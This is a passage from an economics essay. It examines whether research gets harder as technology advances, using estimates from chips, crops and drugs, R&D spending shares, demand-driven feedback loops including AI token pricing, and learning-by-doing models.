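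They generally measured research input by dividing R&D spending by the wages of highly educated workers, and called the result the effective number of researchers. This number stays the same if a laboratory's budget and graduate pay both double, even if the laboratory buys more equipment and hires fewer people. The measure suits a test of the constant-share view, which predicts steady growth when research spending rises only in line with pay.

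Chips are their best-known example. Transistor density grew by a steady 35% a year, but doubling it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If β were zero, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold. An 18-fold increase in research over four decades is growth of about 7% a year, and dividing this by 35% gives a β of 0.2.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares research spending on crops with the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. For medicine, it compares the number of scientific publications or clinical trials with the years of life saved as fewer people died of cancer and heart disease. For listed companies, it compares R&D with growth in measures such as sales and employment. In the American economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed level or declined.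 Jones reports that β was positive in essentially every case studied, meaning that research productivity falls as technology improves.

The next table shows what some of these estimates mean in practice, assuming that λ is one.

| Field | β | Research needed for the same growth rate once technology has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| American economy | about 3 | 8 times as much |
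| Corn and soybeans | about 6 or 7 | 64 to 128 times as much |

Chip density doubles every two years, while crop yields and national productivity take decades to double, so the low β of 0.2 for chips doesn't mean that chip research has been the easiest to sustain. It has to grow by 7% a year to keep progress steady, which is more than the 4.2% by which research grew in Fernald and Jones's data for the whole economy. The size of β also depends on the unit of measurement. If we measured chips by the square root of their density, their growth rate would halve to 17.5% and β would double to 0.4, but research would still have to grow by 7% a year. Changing the unit in this way can't turn a positive β into zero.

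Cunningham and colleagues infer from these results that, in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, better technology alone does not sustain the same rate of progress. With fixed research input, the exponent p from the first section would be 0.8 for chips and about −2 for the American economy. They add that studies of software and AI algorithms also find p below one before counting further feedback.

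### Objections to the estimates

Some critics question whether progress should be measured in percentages. *Must-Read*, a commentary from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, responds to an earlier version of the chip result, which put the increase in researchers at 25-fold. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first. Measured by the density added, each researcher was contributing over a million times more than before. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why a constant percentage rate should be the benchmark.

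This is a good reason not to call chip researchers unproductive, but it doesn't support the constant-share view, which is a claim about steady percentage growth. The objection fails altogether for the American economy, because with a β of 3 the absolute additions from a given amount of research get smaller too.

The deflator, the price index used to convert spending into research input, could also be a source of error. If Bloom and colleagues had adjusted for general inflation instead of graduate pay, their estimates of research growth and β would be higher, because wages have risen more than prices. But if chip specialists became scarce and their pay rose faster than other graduates' pay, the adjusted spending would overstate the growth in research. Scarcity might explain part of the result, but it is hard to believe that it explains all of it, because the cost of chip research would have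 had to rise 18 times as much as graduate pay to bring β down to zero.

Research per product may not have risen, because the industry now makes many more kinds of chips. Jones notes that the case studies were partly meant to test this idea, since the product-variety models require β to be zero within each product line. But the chip industry is not a single product line, and much of its R&D has nothing to do with density. If all chip research in 1971 was aimed at density and only a third of it is today, the relevant research has grown sixfold, and β is about 0.12 instead of 0.2. For β to be zero, the share of research aimed at density would have to have fallen below 6%.

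A field that grows 18-fold may also have to hire less able people. Dividing spending by wages partly corrects for this, because a researcher who earns half as much counts as half a researcher. Any remaining effect lowers λ, much as crowding does, but it doesn't justify assuming that β is zero. If β were zero, research could grow 18-fold without changing the growth rate only if λ were also zero, which would mean that additional research achieves nothing.

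A lower λ does change the forecast for a field whose research input stops growing. The chip data determine only the ratio of λ to β, which is five, so if λ is 0.5, β is 0.1. Steady progress still requires research to grow 7% a year, but if research input stayed constant, the annual rate of progress would fall from 35% to 26% after ten years, compared with 21% in the earlier table. Holding research constant would therefore slow progress less than the published β suggests if crowding or less able recruits explain part of the result.

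The blog Nintil suggests that some companies may instead have become worse at research. It points out that the chip result depends on which firms the calculation includes, and that including Intel sharply lowers measured research productivity. Bloom and colleagues tried several selections and used one that gives a result near the middle. According to the blog, easy discoveries may have run out in physics, but this is unlikely to explain the chip result. The cause matters for forecasts because a better-run competitor can replace a badly run company, but nobody can restore easy discoveries. It matters less for explaining the past, since the industry needed the extra research either way. Worse management at a few companies would also not explain why crops and medicine show the same pattern.

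The dispute has continued, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists critics who argue that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, that the measurements are flawed, or that technology has become less disruptive while research remains as efficient as before. It also finds at least five measures of research productivity in the literature, which do not rise and fall together. For example, it cites Kapoor and Narayanan's observation that the number of publications has grown by orders of magnitude over the past century while measures of breakthroughs have flattened. Someone who counted papers as output could therefore conclude that research has become more productive. Chip density and crop yields avoid this problem because they measure the product itself. The estimates for cancer and heart disease are more vulnerable where they measure research input by publications,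 because they exaggerate how much research has grown if the average paper now represents less work.

These objections make the size of β uncertain, but a positive β still looks much more plausible than a β of zero. Each objection could account for part of the rise in research. If research were not getting harder at all, though, they would together have to account for the whole 18-fold increase in chip research, as well as the increases in very different fields.

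The essay *Draft for comment* argues that ideas can get harder to find without causing stagnation, and that people outside academic economics have misread Bloom and colleagues as showing that progress must stop. Chips became harder to improve for four decades but kept improving at the same rate because research kept growing. On the chip estimates, an industry that spends a constant share of revenue on R&D would have to increase its revenue 7% a year faster than the price of research to keep up that rate. If that price rises with wages and the workforce grows 1% a year, the industry's revenue has to grow 6% a year faster than GDP. Starting from 0.5% of GDP, it could do this for almost 90 years before its revenue equalled the whole of GDP. The limit that population growth sets for a whole economy can therefore be far off for a single industry, provided that its customers keep spending more.

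## What the chip and drug industries show

Chip companies have spent a large share of their revenue on research for decades, and for most of that time chips improved at a steady rate. The share roughly doubled in the first half of the period, and the amount spent grew throughout, so this record is weaker evidence than it seems that a constant share is enough. Drug companies have also spent a large share of their revenue on research, yet new drugs have become far more expensive to develop.

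### Chip companies' research spending

Around 1980, chip companies worldwide typically spent 7–8% of their sales on R&D, according to the market research firm IC Insights in Design & Reuse's *Semiconductor R&D Spending Rises 7% Despite Weak Market* (2013). The share rose to 10–12% by the early 1990s and to more than 15% in the 2000s, with a peak of 17.5% in 2008. It has since fluctuated without rising further. American companies make about half of the world's chip sales. They spent more than 15% of their sales on R&D in every year from 2001 to 2024, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025).

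| Companies | Year | Sales | R&D spending | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2012 | $318bn | $53bn | 16.7% |
| World | 2018 | $497bn | $65bn | 13.0% |
| World | 2021 | $545bn | $71bn | 13.1% |
| American | 2001 | $71bn | about $13bn | about 19% |
| American | 2024 | $318bn | $70bn | 22% |
| American | 2025 | $425bn | $77bn | 18% |

The figures in the last row come from LaRocca (2026), *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*. American chip companies spent almost the same share of revenue on R&D in 2025 as in 2001, but their R&D spending in dollars was nearly six times as high.

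Over a longer period the increase is much larger. Electronic Design's *Semiconductor R&D Spending Will Step Up After Slowing* reports that from 1978 to 2018 the industry's revenue grew 12.0% a year and its R&D spending 14.5%. At these rates, revenue grew about 93-fold and R&D spending about 225-fold. If companies had kept the share at its 1978 level, R&D spending would still have grown 93-fold, so most of the increase came from revenue and the rest from the rising share. Chips improved steadily while companies both spent a high share of revenue on research and increased that spending by more than 10% a year, so the record alone can't show which of the two mattered.

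Companies do not seem to hold the share fixed from one year to the next. Sales often drop sharply, but total chip R&D fell in only four of the years between the 1980s and 2021, according to Evertiq's *Semiconductor R&D spending to rise 9% after record in 2021* (2022). In 2019 sales fell 12% and R&D fell 1%, which pushed the share up. The Semiconductor Industry Association attributes the dips in the share in 2003–2004 and 2020–2021 to revenue growing faster than companies expected, not to budget cuts. The stable share is therefore a long-run average. Research budgets follow revenue over several years, and in any single year the share mostly reflects how good sales were.

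### What a constant share would have bought

The formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of what would have happened if the share had never risen. Revenue grew 12% a year, so if researchers' pay rose 4.5% a year between 1978 and 2018, a constant share would have let research input grow by about 7% a year. According to Bloom and colleagues' count of chip researchers, steady progress required about that much growth, so on their estimate a constant share would have been enough.

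The industry's total R&D grew faster, by about 9% a year after the same adjustment for pay. If the industry needed all of this growth to raise density by 35% a year, a constant share would have raised it by only about 26% a year, doubling it every 2.6 years instead of every two. How close a constant share would have come to sustaining the pace depends on how much of the industry's research contributed to density. Either way, it would have come close only because revenue was growing by 12% a year.

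Chip revenue has grown more slowly since 2001. World sales rose from $139 billion that year to $630.5 billion in 2024, or 6.8% a year. If researchers' pay rose 3% a year, spending a constant share of revenue on R&D allowed research effort to grow by less than 4% a year. If each 1% of growth in research effort sustains 5% of progress, as in the chip estimates, this supports long-run progress of about 18% a year, roughly half the old rate.

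Chip R&D spending grew even more slowly from 2008 to 2018. Electronic Design puts its growth at 3.3% a year in the first five years and 3.6% in the next five, barely faster than pay. If research input grew 1% a year over this period and β is 0.2, the equation predicts that progress would slow from 35% to 22% a year within ten years, so that density would double about every three years.

Moore's Law did slow. NVIDIA (2026), the leading designer of AI chips, treats this as settled in its annual report, though it benefits from the idea because it sells an alternative to general-purpose processors. Growth in R&D spending collapsed when the R&D share of revenue was at or near its peak. A slowdown would therefore be expected if steady improvement requires research input to keep growing, but a theory in which only the share matters would not have predicted it.

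Other explanations are possible, however. Transistors had become so small that they leaked current and overheated, which would have made progress harder however much companies spent. Research may also have slowed less than the spending figures suggest. Electronic Design counts more than 90 mergers and acquisitions since 2015, worth over $250 billion. These deals allowed companies to cut overlapping projects, and so to spend less without necessarily learning less.

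The choice of measure also matters, because processor speed never grew as steadily as transistor counts. *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* (Pillai, 2011) measures performance by how quickly a processor runs a given set of programs, and divides 1971 to 2008 into three phases. The table below lists them with IC Insights' figures for the R&D share.

| Period | R&D share of world chip sales | Growth rate of processor performance |
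|---|---|---|
| 1971–1989 | 7–8% around 1980 | starting rate |
| 1990–2000 | 10–12% in the early 1990s | almost twice the starting rate |
| 2001–2008 | more than 15% | less than half the rate of the 1990s |

The price of a given amount of performance also fell faster in the 1990s than after 2000. The industry thus spent the highest share of its revenue on research when performance grew most slowly. A delay between research and results could explain part of this, but the table gives little evidence that a given share produces a given rate of improvement.

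### A pace that the industry planned

Transistor counts may have grown steadily because companies aimed for a steady rate. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Gordon Moore (2006), co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, argues that the law named after him is about economics. He compares the chip business to selling real estate, with finished silicon priced at around a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had worked in the industry. At a constant price per acre, doubling the density of transistors halves the price of each one, and increasing density by 35% a year cuts that price by about 26% a year. A company that falls behind has to sell slower chips that cost more to make, which Moore calls catastrophic.

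According to Moore, the industry did not analyse its pace at first, but companies gradually recognised the pattern and tried to continue it. The Semiconductor Industry Association then made it a formal goal in a roadmap, which called for a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years. Once everyone expected three years, companies began to aim for two to get ahead of their competitors. Moore regards this as a strong example of how awareness of the trend drove the industry.

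Yudkowsky suggested in 2013 that Intel had set its research budget to match the pace of progress it expected. If so, the budget depended on the rate of progress at least as much as the reverse. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees in any weather, so the room's heat loss can be inferred from the heating bill but not from the steady temperature.

Intel's R&D spending rose from 9.3% of sales in 1995 to 16.0% in 2000, 16.4% in 2010 and 22.4% in 2016, according to I-Connect007's *Intel Continues to Drive Semiconductor Industry R&D Spending*. We would expect such a rise if a company kept up a fixed pace of improvement while research got harder and revenue didn't keep up with its cost. The figures don't prove this explanation, because Intel also moved into new products over these years, and a company may raise its R&D share for many reasons. But they do show that Intel's steady pace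 was not the result of spending a constant share of revenue on R&D.

A plan also has limits. Between 1959 and 1965, the number of components on the most advanced chips doubled every year, and Moore correctly predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he attributed more than half of the progress to larger chips and smaller components, and most of the rest to eliminating wasted space. The active parts of the newest memory chips were already as close together as possible, so this last source of progress was about to run out. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years, but only after five more years at the old pace. It lengthened immediately, because natural radiation corrupted the data in the new memory chips and they failed as a product.

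This is a clear case of research getting harder as easy improvements run out. It also means that the steady two-year doubling does not go back to the first chips. Doubling was faster from 1959 until about 1975, then slowed to the two-year rate and stayed there for decades.

### Research by the industry's suppliers

A chip company's progress may depend more on equipment developed by other firms than on its own R&D budget. Pillai argues that a processor company mainly decides when to buy new equipment, whereas economists often assume that a company improves its product by paying a fixed cost for higher quality. Firms such as Nikon, Canon and ASML develop machines that can make smaller transistors, and companies such as Intel and AMD adopt them. Between 1971 and 2008, Intel went through fourteen generations of equipment, and transistors shrank by a factor of 222.

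In Pillai's model, equipment makers produce innovations at random times but at a constant average rate, and each innovation shrinks the smallest possible transistor by the same percentage. A processor company upgrades once it has fallen a certain distance behind the best available equipment. Long-run performance growth depends on how often equipment makers innovate and how efficiently processor companies use the results. After fitting the model to data, Pillai attributes the acceleration of the 1990s to faster innovation by equipment makers, and the slowdown after 2000 to processor companies using the innovations less efficiently.

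The model treats the company's decision in detail but takes the rate of upstream innovation as given and assumes that each innovation brings the same proportional improvement. It therefore describes what happens when suppliers deliver regular improvements, but not how much they must spend to do so, which is what the two schools dispute.

If equipment makers do much of the research, the R&D shares of chip companies understate the research that goes into chips, because part of the price of each machine pays for its development. The correction for American companies is probably small. They spent $49.5 billion on buildings and machines in 2024, and the Semiconductor Industry Association gives an R&D share of 11.4% for makers of chip equipment. At that rate, at most $5.6 billion of the spending paid for suppliers' research. Adding this would raise the industry's R&D share from 22% to just under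 24%. The full correction would be larger, because this calculation leaves out machines that foreign manufacturers buy to make chips designed by American companies.

### Jumping from one technology to the next

An exponential trend can also outlast the technology that began it. Progress in a single technology often follows an S-shaped curve, but if engineers switch to a new one at about the time the old one levels off, the successive curves can together look like one long exponential. Computing moved this way from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes, then to individual transistors, and then to chips.

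Smaller jumps have happened within the chip era. The clock speed of processors, the number of basic steps they perform per second, rose from about 5 million in 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000. It then levelled off at around 3.5 billion because faster chips produced too much heat. Designers responded by putting several processors on one chip, so chips could keep doing more calculations per second as long as programmers could divide up the work. In its annual report, Nvidia describes a larger jump of the same kind, from general-purpose processors to chips specialised for tasks such as AI.

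Jumping explains how improvement can continue beyond the limits of any one technology. Whether a constant share of revenue can pay for it depends on what each jump costs. Suppose every technology improves a hundredfold before it stalls, and the trend is a doubling every two years. Engineers then need a new technology about every 13 years. If each one takes as much research as the last, a fixed research input sustains the trend, and β over the whole series is zero, even though research gets harder within each technology. But if each takes three times as much research as the last, research input has to grow by about 8% a year, which corresponds to a β of 0.24.

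Chips look more like the second case. Bloom and colleagues counted an 18-fold increase in chip research since the early 1970s. Materials and designs changed many times over that period, but these changes did not keep the cost of progress down. Moore gives some idea of why. The insulating layer in a transistor had become only a few molecules thick, and finding a replacement that leaked less took what he calls a tremendous amount of work. The next machines for printing circuits needed mirrors more accurate than those of the Hubble Space Telescope. The price of such equipment was rising exponentially, and capital costs were growing faster than the industry's revenue.

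### New medicines per research dollar

The drug industry is a harder case for the constant-share view. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of industry R&D spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of around 80-fold. They called this trend Eroom's Law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's Law.

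Drug companies spent a high and rising share of their revenue on R&D, while the research behind each new drug became steadily more expensive. In the international ranking that the Semiconductor Industry Association uses, American drug and biotechnology companies spent 21.5% of sales on R&D, more than any other major industry. Estimates vary with the companies they include, and Semiconductor Digest gives 15.4% for the sector worldwide in 2019. The US Congressional Budget Office reported in 2021 that the share had nearly doubled since 2000.

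Research became harder at a similar rate in chips and drugs, although the names of the two laws suggest that the industries are opposites. The research needed for one new drug doubled about every nine years, and the research needed to keep chip density growing at a constant rate doubled about every ten. The comparison is rough because the drug figure is adjusted for general inflation and the chip figure for researchers' pay. The extra spending maintained the same percentage improvement in chips each year, but only roughly the same number of new drugs.

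This could still amount to steady growth if each new drug improved medicine by a fixed percentage, as innovations do in Aghion and Howitt's model. But according to Ha and Howitt, a constant share spent on R&D would sustain that growth only if each innovation took the same fraction of the economy's resources. New drugs took a growing fraction. The American economy grew about sevenfold between 1950 and 2010, while the cost of a new drug rose about 80-fold, making it more than ten times as expensive relative to GDP.

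Counting drugs gives a cure for a common disease the same weight as a slightly better version of an existing pill. Approval also comes a decade or more after the research, so comparing this year's drugs with this year's spending overstates the cost of each drug. This delay cannot explain the decline, however, because if spending grows steadily, the delay inflates the cost by about the same factor every year.

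What the decline implies about β depends on its causes. Scannell and colleagues emphasise that a new drug has to improve on all the successful drugs that came before it, most of which are now cheap. This is close to what β represents, because past progress makes further progress harder. They also blame more cautious regulators, companies' tendency to respond to problems by spending more, and too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules against single targets in the body. These last three causes make research less productive but are not a necessary result of progress, so a better-run industry or a different regulator could in principle reverse them.

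The decline has partly reversed. Scannell and other researchers reported in 2020 that it had stopped around 2010. The Congressional Budget Office counted an average of 38 approvals a year in the 2010s, 60% more than in the previous decade, and the regulator approved 50 new drugs in 2024. This is evidence that the earlier decline was not inevitable, but the recovery is small compared with the fall. After inflation, the industry spent about ten times as much on research in 2019 as in a typical year of the 1980s, and it received a little over twice as many approvals. About half of recent approvals are for rare diseases, where trials tend to be smaller and fewer patients benefit. Drug companies may have moved to easier problems, much as chip designers did when they stopped raising clock speeds, and approvals per dollar could fall again once those problems are solved.

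### When revenue outruns research

The share of revenue a company spends on R&D can change sharply, as Nvidia's has recently. *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements* shows that the company's revenue has risen steeply with demand for AI chips.

| Year to January | Revenue | R&D spending | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9bn | $8.7bn | 14.2% |
| 2025 | $130.5bn | $12.9bn | 9.9% |
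| 2026 | $215.9bn | $18.5bn | 8.6% |

In two years the share fell by two-fifths and research spending more than doubled. If Nvidia had kept the share at 14.2%, it would have spent $30.7 billion in the last of these years, three and a half times as much as two years before. A company can hardly recruit and train engineers that fast, and because of crowding, the gain would be much smaller than the increase in spending. Revenue has kept growing since then, reaching $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, 106% more than a year earlier (NVIDIA, 2026).

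Intel's R&D share, by contrast, rose as its revenue fell. It spent about $13 billion on R&D in 2016 and $16.5 billion in 2024, when TechSpot put its R&D share at 33.6% of revenue. These figures imply that its R&D spending rose by about a quarter while its revenue fell by about 15%. Evertiq describes Intel's 2021 budget increase as part of an effort to regain the lead in manufacturing technology, so a high share had not kept Intel ahead. In 2024 Intel's share was three times Nvidia's, but it spent only about a third more.

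Very small companies can spend an even larger share of their revenue on research. TrendForce's *Moore Threads, MetaX Reportedly Top NVIDIA in R&D Ratios* reports that Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of AI chips, spent about half in early 2026. The share is this high mainly because the company still sells so little.

These cases show that the R&D share is a poor measure of how much research a company does or how fast that research is growing. They do not show that Nvidia could spend a smaller share forever without slowing down. The chips it sold in these years came from research it had paid for earlier, when the share was higher, and two years is too short a time to see the effect of a lower share. Its products also depend on research by other companies, including TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its most advanced chips. Nor can revenue be used to measure how much Nvidia's chips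 improved, because demand for AI grew so quickly.

The whole American chip industry may be going through something similar. Its sales rose by a third in 2025 and its R&D by a tenth, so R&D fell from 22% of sales to 18%. LaRocca cites a forecast that world chip sales will almost double in 2026, to $1.5 trillion. If American companies' sales grow at the same rate, they would need to raise R&D from $77 billion to about $145 billion to keep it at 18% of sales. A smaller increase would lower the share again, even though the industry would be doing more research than ever.

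## When better technology raises the revenue that pays for research

In semi-endogenous theory, steady improvement requires growing research input. For a single industry, some of that growth may come from the technology itself, because customers may spend more as the product improves. How much depends largely on how much more customers buy when prices fall. If their purchases rise enough, the industry needs no outside source of growth.

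### The strength of the revenue loop

Suppose that A measures how much of the product a dollar buys, so that the price falls as 1/A. The price elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, quantity rises as A^ε. Revenue is price times quantity, so it changes as

(1/A) · A^ε = A^(ε−1)

and the revenue elasticity η (eta), the percentage by which revenue rises when technology improves by 1%, is ε − 1. If ε is 1.5, halving the price increases revenue by 41%. If ε is one, customers spend the same amount at any price. If ε is 0.5, halving the price cuts revenue by 29%, and progress shrinks the budget for further research.

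Revenue may also grow for reasons that have nothing to do with the technology, such as a growing population. Let n be this outside growth minus the growth in the price of research. With a constant R&D share, research input then grows at n + η · g_A. In the long run technology grows at r times the growth of research input, so its steady rate is

g = r · n ÷ (1 − r · η)

The product r · η is the loop strength. For example, suppose r is one, η is 0.5 and n is 4%. Outside demand alone would support technological growth of 4% a year. This improvement raises revenue by another 2%, which pays for research that improves technology by another 2%. That raises revenue by another 1%, and so on. Technology therefore grows by 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 8% a year.

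The following table keeps r at one and varies only the price elasticity.

| Price elasticity | Loop strength | Outside demand grows 4% a year | Outside demand does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.7% a year | fades |
| 1 | 0 | 4% a year | fades |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 8% a year | fades |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 40% a year | fades |
| 2 | 1 | accelerates | steady exponential growth |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | hyperbolic | hyperbolic |

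Steady growth without outside help again occurs only at a knife-edge threshold. Below that threshold, any positive outside growth leads to a steady rate, which the loop multiplies. Technology may take a long time to reach that rate. If the technology in the example starts growing at 4% a year and λ is one, its growth takes about 27 years to reach 6%, halfway to the final 8%.

The loop also makes a higher R&D share more valuable. Without it, doubling the share would eventually make the technology in the example twice as good as it would otherwise have been. With a loop strength of 0.5, the technology becomes four times as good, because the extra progress brings in revenue that pays for more research. The growth rate still returns to 8%. A higher share permanently raises the growth rate, as it does in the first-generation models, only when the loop strength is exactly one and outside demand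 does not grow.

The loop sustains itself if ε is at least 1 + 1/r. If r is one third, as Jones assumes for the American economy, ε would have to be four. For chips, where r is about five, it would only have to be 1.2.

### Why steady growth does not reveal its cause

We can calculate r from a record of steady growth by taking the ratio of the growth rates of technology and research input, but we can't determine from the record why research input grew. Research input for chips grew about 7% a year, roughly what a constant share of revenue could have paid for. Revenue could have grown because of outside demand, because chips were getting better, or both, and any combination that adds up to 7% fits the record equally well.

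| Price elasticity | Outside growth | Growth due to better chips | Loop strength | Progress ten years after outside growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7% | 0% | 0 | 21% a year |
| 1.1 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.5 | 26% a year |
| 1.2 | 0% | 7% | 1 | 35% a year |

(The last column assumes λ = 1 and β = 0.2.) The three histories look the same while growth stays steady, but they imply very different futures. The whole range from no loop to a self-sustaining one also corresponds to elasticities between 1.0 and 1.2, and few elasticity estimates are that precise.

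Outside demand is also hard to define. The smartphone created a huge market for chips. Some of that market belongs to the loop, because nobody could have built a smartphone with the chips of 1980, though the invention itself could be treated as an outside event. An elasticity measured over a few months doesn't include such new uses. Measuring over decades would include them, but might overstate the effect of cheaper chips, because the inventions behind those uses also needed other things.

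Sudden changes are more informative than steady trends. If a price changes for reasons unrelated to demand, as when a company offers a temporary discount, we can estimate ε from the change in sales. If demand jumps for reasons unrelated to price, as in a war, we can see how much the additional sales speed up progress.

### How strongly customers respond to price

Long-run figures for chips put the elasticity close to the threshold of 1.2. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, estimates that the quality-adjusted prices of memory chips and microprocessors fell by roughly 30% a year from 1974 to 1995. Prices therefore halved about every two years, the same time it took density to double, so it is reasonable to treat the price as 1/A over this period. Chip manufacturing grew from 0.13% of American GDP in 1975 to 0.70% in 1995.

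Over those twenty years, prices fell about 1,250-fold and the industry grew 5.4-fold relative to GDP. If demand would otherwise have kept pace with GDP, this implies an elasticity of about 1.24 and, with an r of five, a loop strength of about 1.2. But if half of the industry's growth relative to GDP came from new uses that did not depend on cheaper chips, the elasticity was 1.12 and the loop strength 0.6. American manufacturers were also losing ground to foreign ones, so the American figures understate the growth of the world market, which makes these estimates too low. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the loop strength was above or below one.

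Prices do not always track technology this closely. In the late 1990s they fell by more than 60% a year, and Flamm attributes much of this to temporary causes such as fiercer competition and shorter product lives. Revenue from such price cuts is a poor guide to what the same amount of technical progress would bring in.

Better chips can also strengthen the loop by making research cheaper. Flamm later described the industry's progress as self-reinforcing because cheaper computers made it cheaper to model and engineer the next chips. Suppose computing makes up a tenth of the cost of chip research and the price of computing falls as 1/A. Each 1% improvement in chips then makes research 0.1% cheaper, which has the same effect as adding 0.1 to η. If r is five, this would add 0.5 to the loop strength.

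Estimates for individual kinds of chips can be much higher than 1.24. Finan and Amundsen put the elasticity of American demand for memory chips at 1.8 in 1985. Between 1978 and 1981, the price of the standard memory chip of the time fell by about three quarters while sales rose about tenfold, which suggests an elasticity of about 1.6. But some buyers were switching from the previous generation of chips, so sales of one generation overstate the growth of the whole market. An elasticity of 1.8 can't have applied to the whole industry for long, because a 1,250-fold fall in prices would then have increased spending on chips about 300-fold relative to GDP.

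In 2026, memory became much more expensive instead, as AI data centres bought up the supply. For phone makers, this was close to an experiment, because the price rise did not come from demand for phones. According to *Demand Destruction*, a newsletter article, memory rose from about 15% of a phone's component cost to about 35%, and forecasts for phone sales in 2026 went from 2% growth to a 13% decline. If the cost of other components did not change, spending on memory per phone tripled while expected phone sales fell by 15%. Some manufacturers also reduced the memory in a phone from 12 to 8 gigabytes. Even if they all did, the elasticity would be at most about 0.5. This is a short-run figure based on forecasts, and phone makers would respond more strongly given years to redesign their products.

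Elasticities will probably fall as a technology matures. At first, a lower price brings in people who could not afford the product, but eventually almost everyone who wants one has it. A component's price also matters less to buyers as it falls. If memory makes up 35% of a phone's component cost, halving its price reduces that cost by 17.5%. If it makes up 2%, halving its price saves only 1%, which will persuade hardly anyone to buy a phone. Demand for the component then rises only if designers find a use for more of it in each phone.

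Elasticity can't stay above one forever, because an industry's revenue can't outgrow GDP indefinitely. New uses can postpone the decline, as personal computers, phones and AI have each done for chips.

A lower elasticity would slow progress. If r is five and outside demand grows 1% a year faster than the price of research, technology grows 10% a year at an elasticity of 1.1, 5% at an elasticity of one, and 3.3% at 0.9. Growing sales may therefore not be enough to maintain the pace of innovation. *The Impact of Innovation and Market Demand on Market Structure* (Siebert and Zulehner, 2008) found that demand for memory chips rose steadily from 1974 to 2004 while the pace of innovation kept falling. We would expect this pattern if the loop strength were below one, but slower growth in research spending for other reasons could also produce it.

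### Demand for AI models

AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate short-run price elasticities just above one for AI models. At an elasticity of 1.1, η would be 0.1, and a loop that worked only through lower prices would need an r of ten to sustain itself. Demirer and colleagues conclude that there is little scope for the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it becomes cheaper to use that the expected savings disappear.

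*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through the online marketplace OpenRouter, likewise describes overall demand as inelastic, but it finds some evidence of the paradox among the cheapest and fastest models, which people began to use for many more tasks. Comparing different models is a poor way to measure price responses, however, because an expensive model may be popular for its quality. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) points out that researchers would need to observe price changes for the same model, and that customers may respond differently to a short discount than to a lasting price cut.

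OpenAI made such price changes in 2026, when it offered large discounts on two new models, Terra and Luna, from July 27 to August 14. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use on the marketplace rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, which stayed at its list price, rose only 1.1-fold, so general growth in demand explains little of the increase for Terra and Luna.

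Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports a cut of roughly 80% in Luna's list price. If the price customers actually paid fell by the same percentage, they spent almost three times as much on Luna as before, and its elasticity was about 1.6. But this is the elasticity for one model, and most of the share that OpenAI gained came from other AI companies. One company can increase its revenue this way without increasing the sector's, as with the two firms that compete for a fixed market in Hartmann's formula. The elasticity for AI as a whole must therefore have been lower, possibly much lower.

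*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) distinguishes two ways software developers may respond to a lower price. They may switch to the cheaper model or use more tokens per unit of output. Developers who switch between AI companies add little to the sector's revenue, and those who have already built a product on AI may have little use for more tokens. But cheaper tokens could lead other developers to build products that would not have been profitable before, which takes longer than the few weeks a discount lasts.

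The revenue elasticity of AI could also be much larger than ε − 1. That formula assumes that better technology only makes the same product cheaper, but a better model may do work that no quantity of a weaker model's output could replace. *State of AI* finds heavy use of expensive models, which suggests that many customers will pay for quality. Price elasticities are therefore of little use for predicting how much revenue a much more capable model would bring in.

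### Learning by doing

Companies also improve their products by making them. In 1936, Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a given model of aircraft falls as a power of the number already built. Economists call this Wright's law, and write it as

cost = constant × Z^(−b)

where Z is cumulative production, often called experience, and b is the learning exponent. If b is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production reduces the cost by 20%. If this improvement comes purely from practice, an industry can make progress even with an R&D share of zero.

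Learning by doing creates a loop of its own, because lower costs increase sales and higher sales add experience. If price equals cost, annual production is proportional to Z^(b·ε). Annual production is also the speed at which Z grows, so

dZ/dt = k · Z^(b·ε)

This is the equation from the first section, with Z in place of A and b · ε as the exponent p. Growth is exponential if b · ε is exactly one, fades if it is less, and becomes hyperbolic if it is more. The condition contains ε instead of ε − 1 because experience depends on how many units the industry makes, not on how much it earns. When ε is one, cheaper products bring in no more money for research but still add to experience.

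| Cost reduction per doubling of production | Learning exponent b | Elasticity at which learning sustains itself |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 1.4 |

At the common figure of 20%, the elasticity would have to be well above any estimate for chips or AI. The US Office of Technology Assessment put b at 0.28 for chips in 1983. With that value, the loop strength would be only 0.5 even at the high elasticity of 1.8 for memory chips.

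As with research, a weaker loop still amplifies outside growth. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate a model by William Nordhaus in which demand grows at an outside rate d and costs also fall at a rate a for reasons unrelated to experience. In the long run,

annual fall in cost = (a + b · d) ÷ (1 − b · ε)

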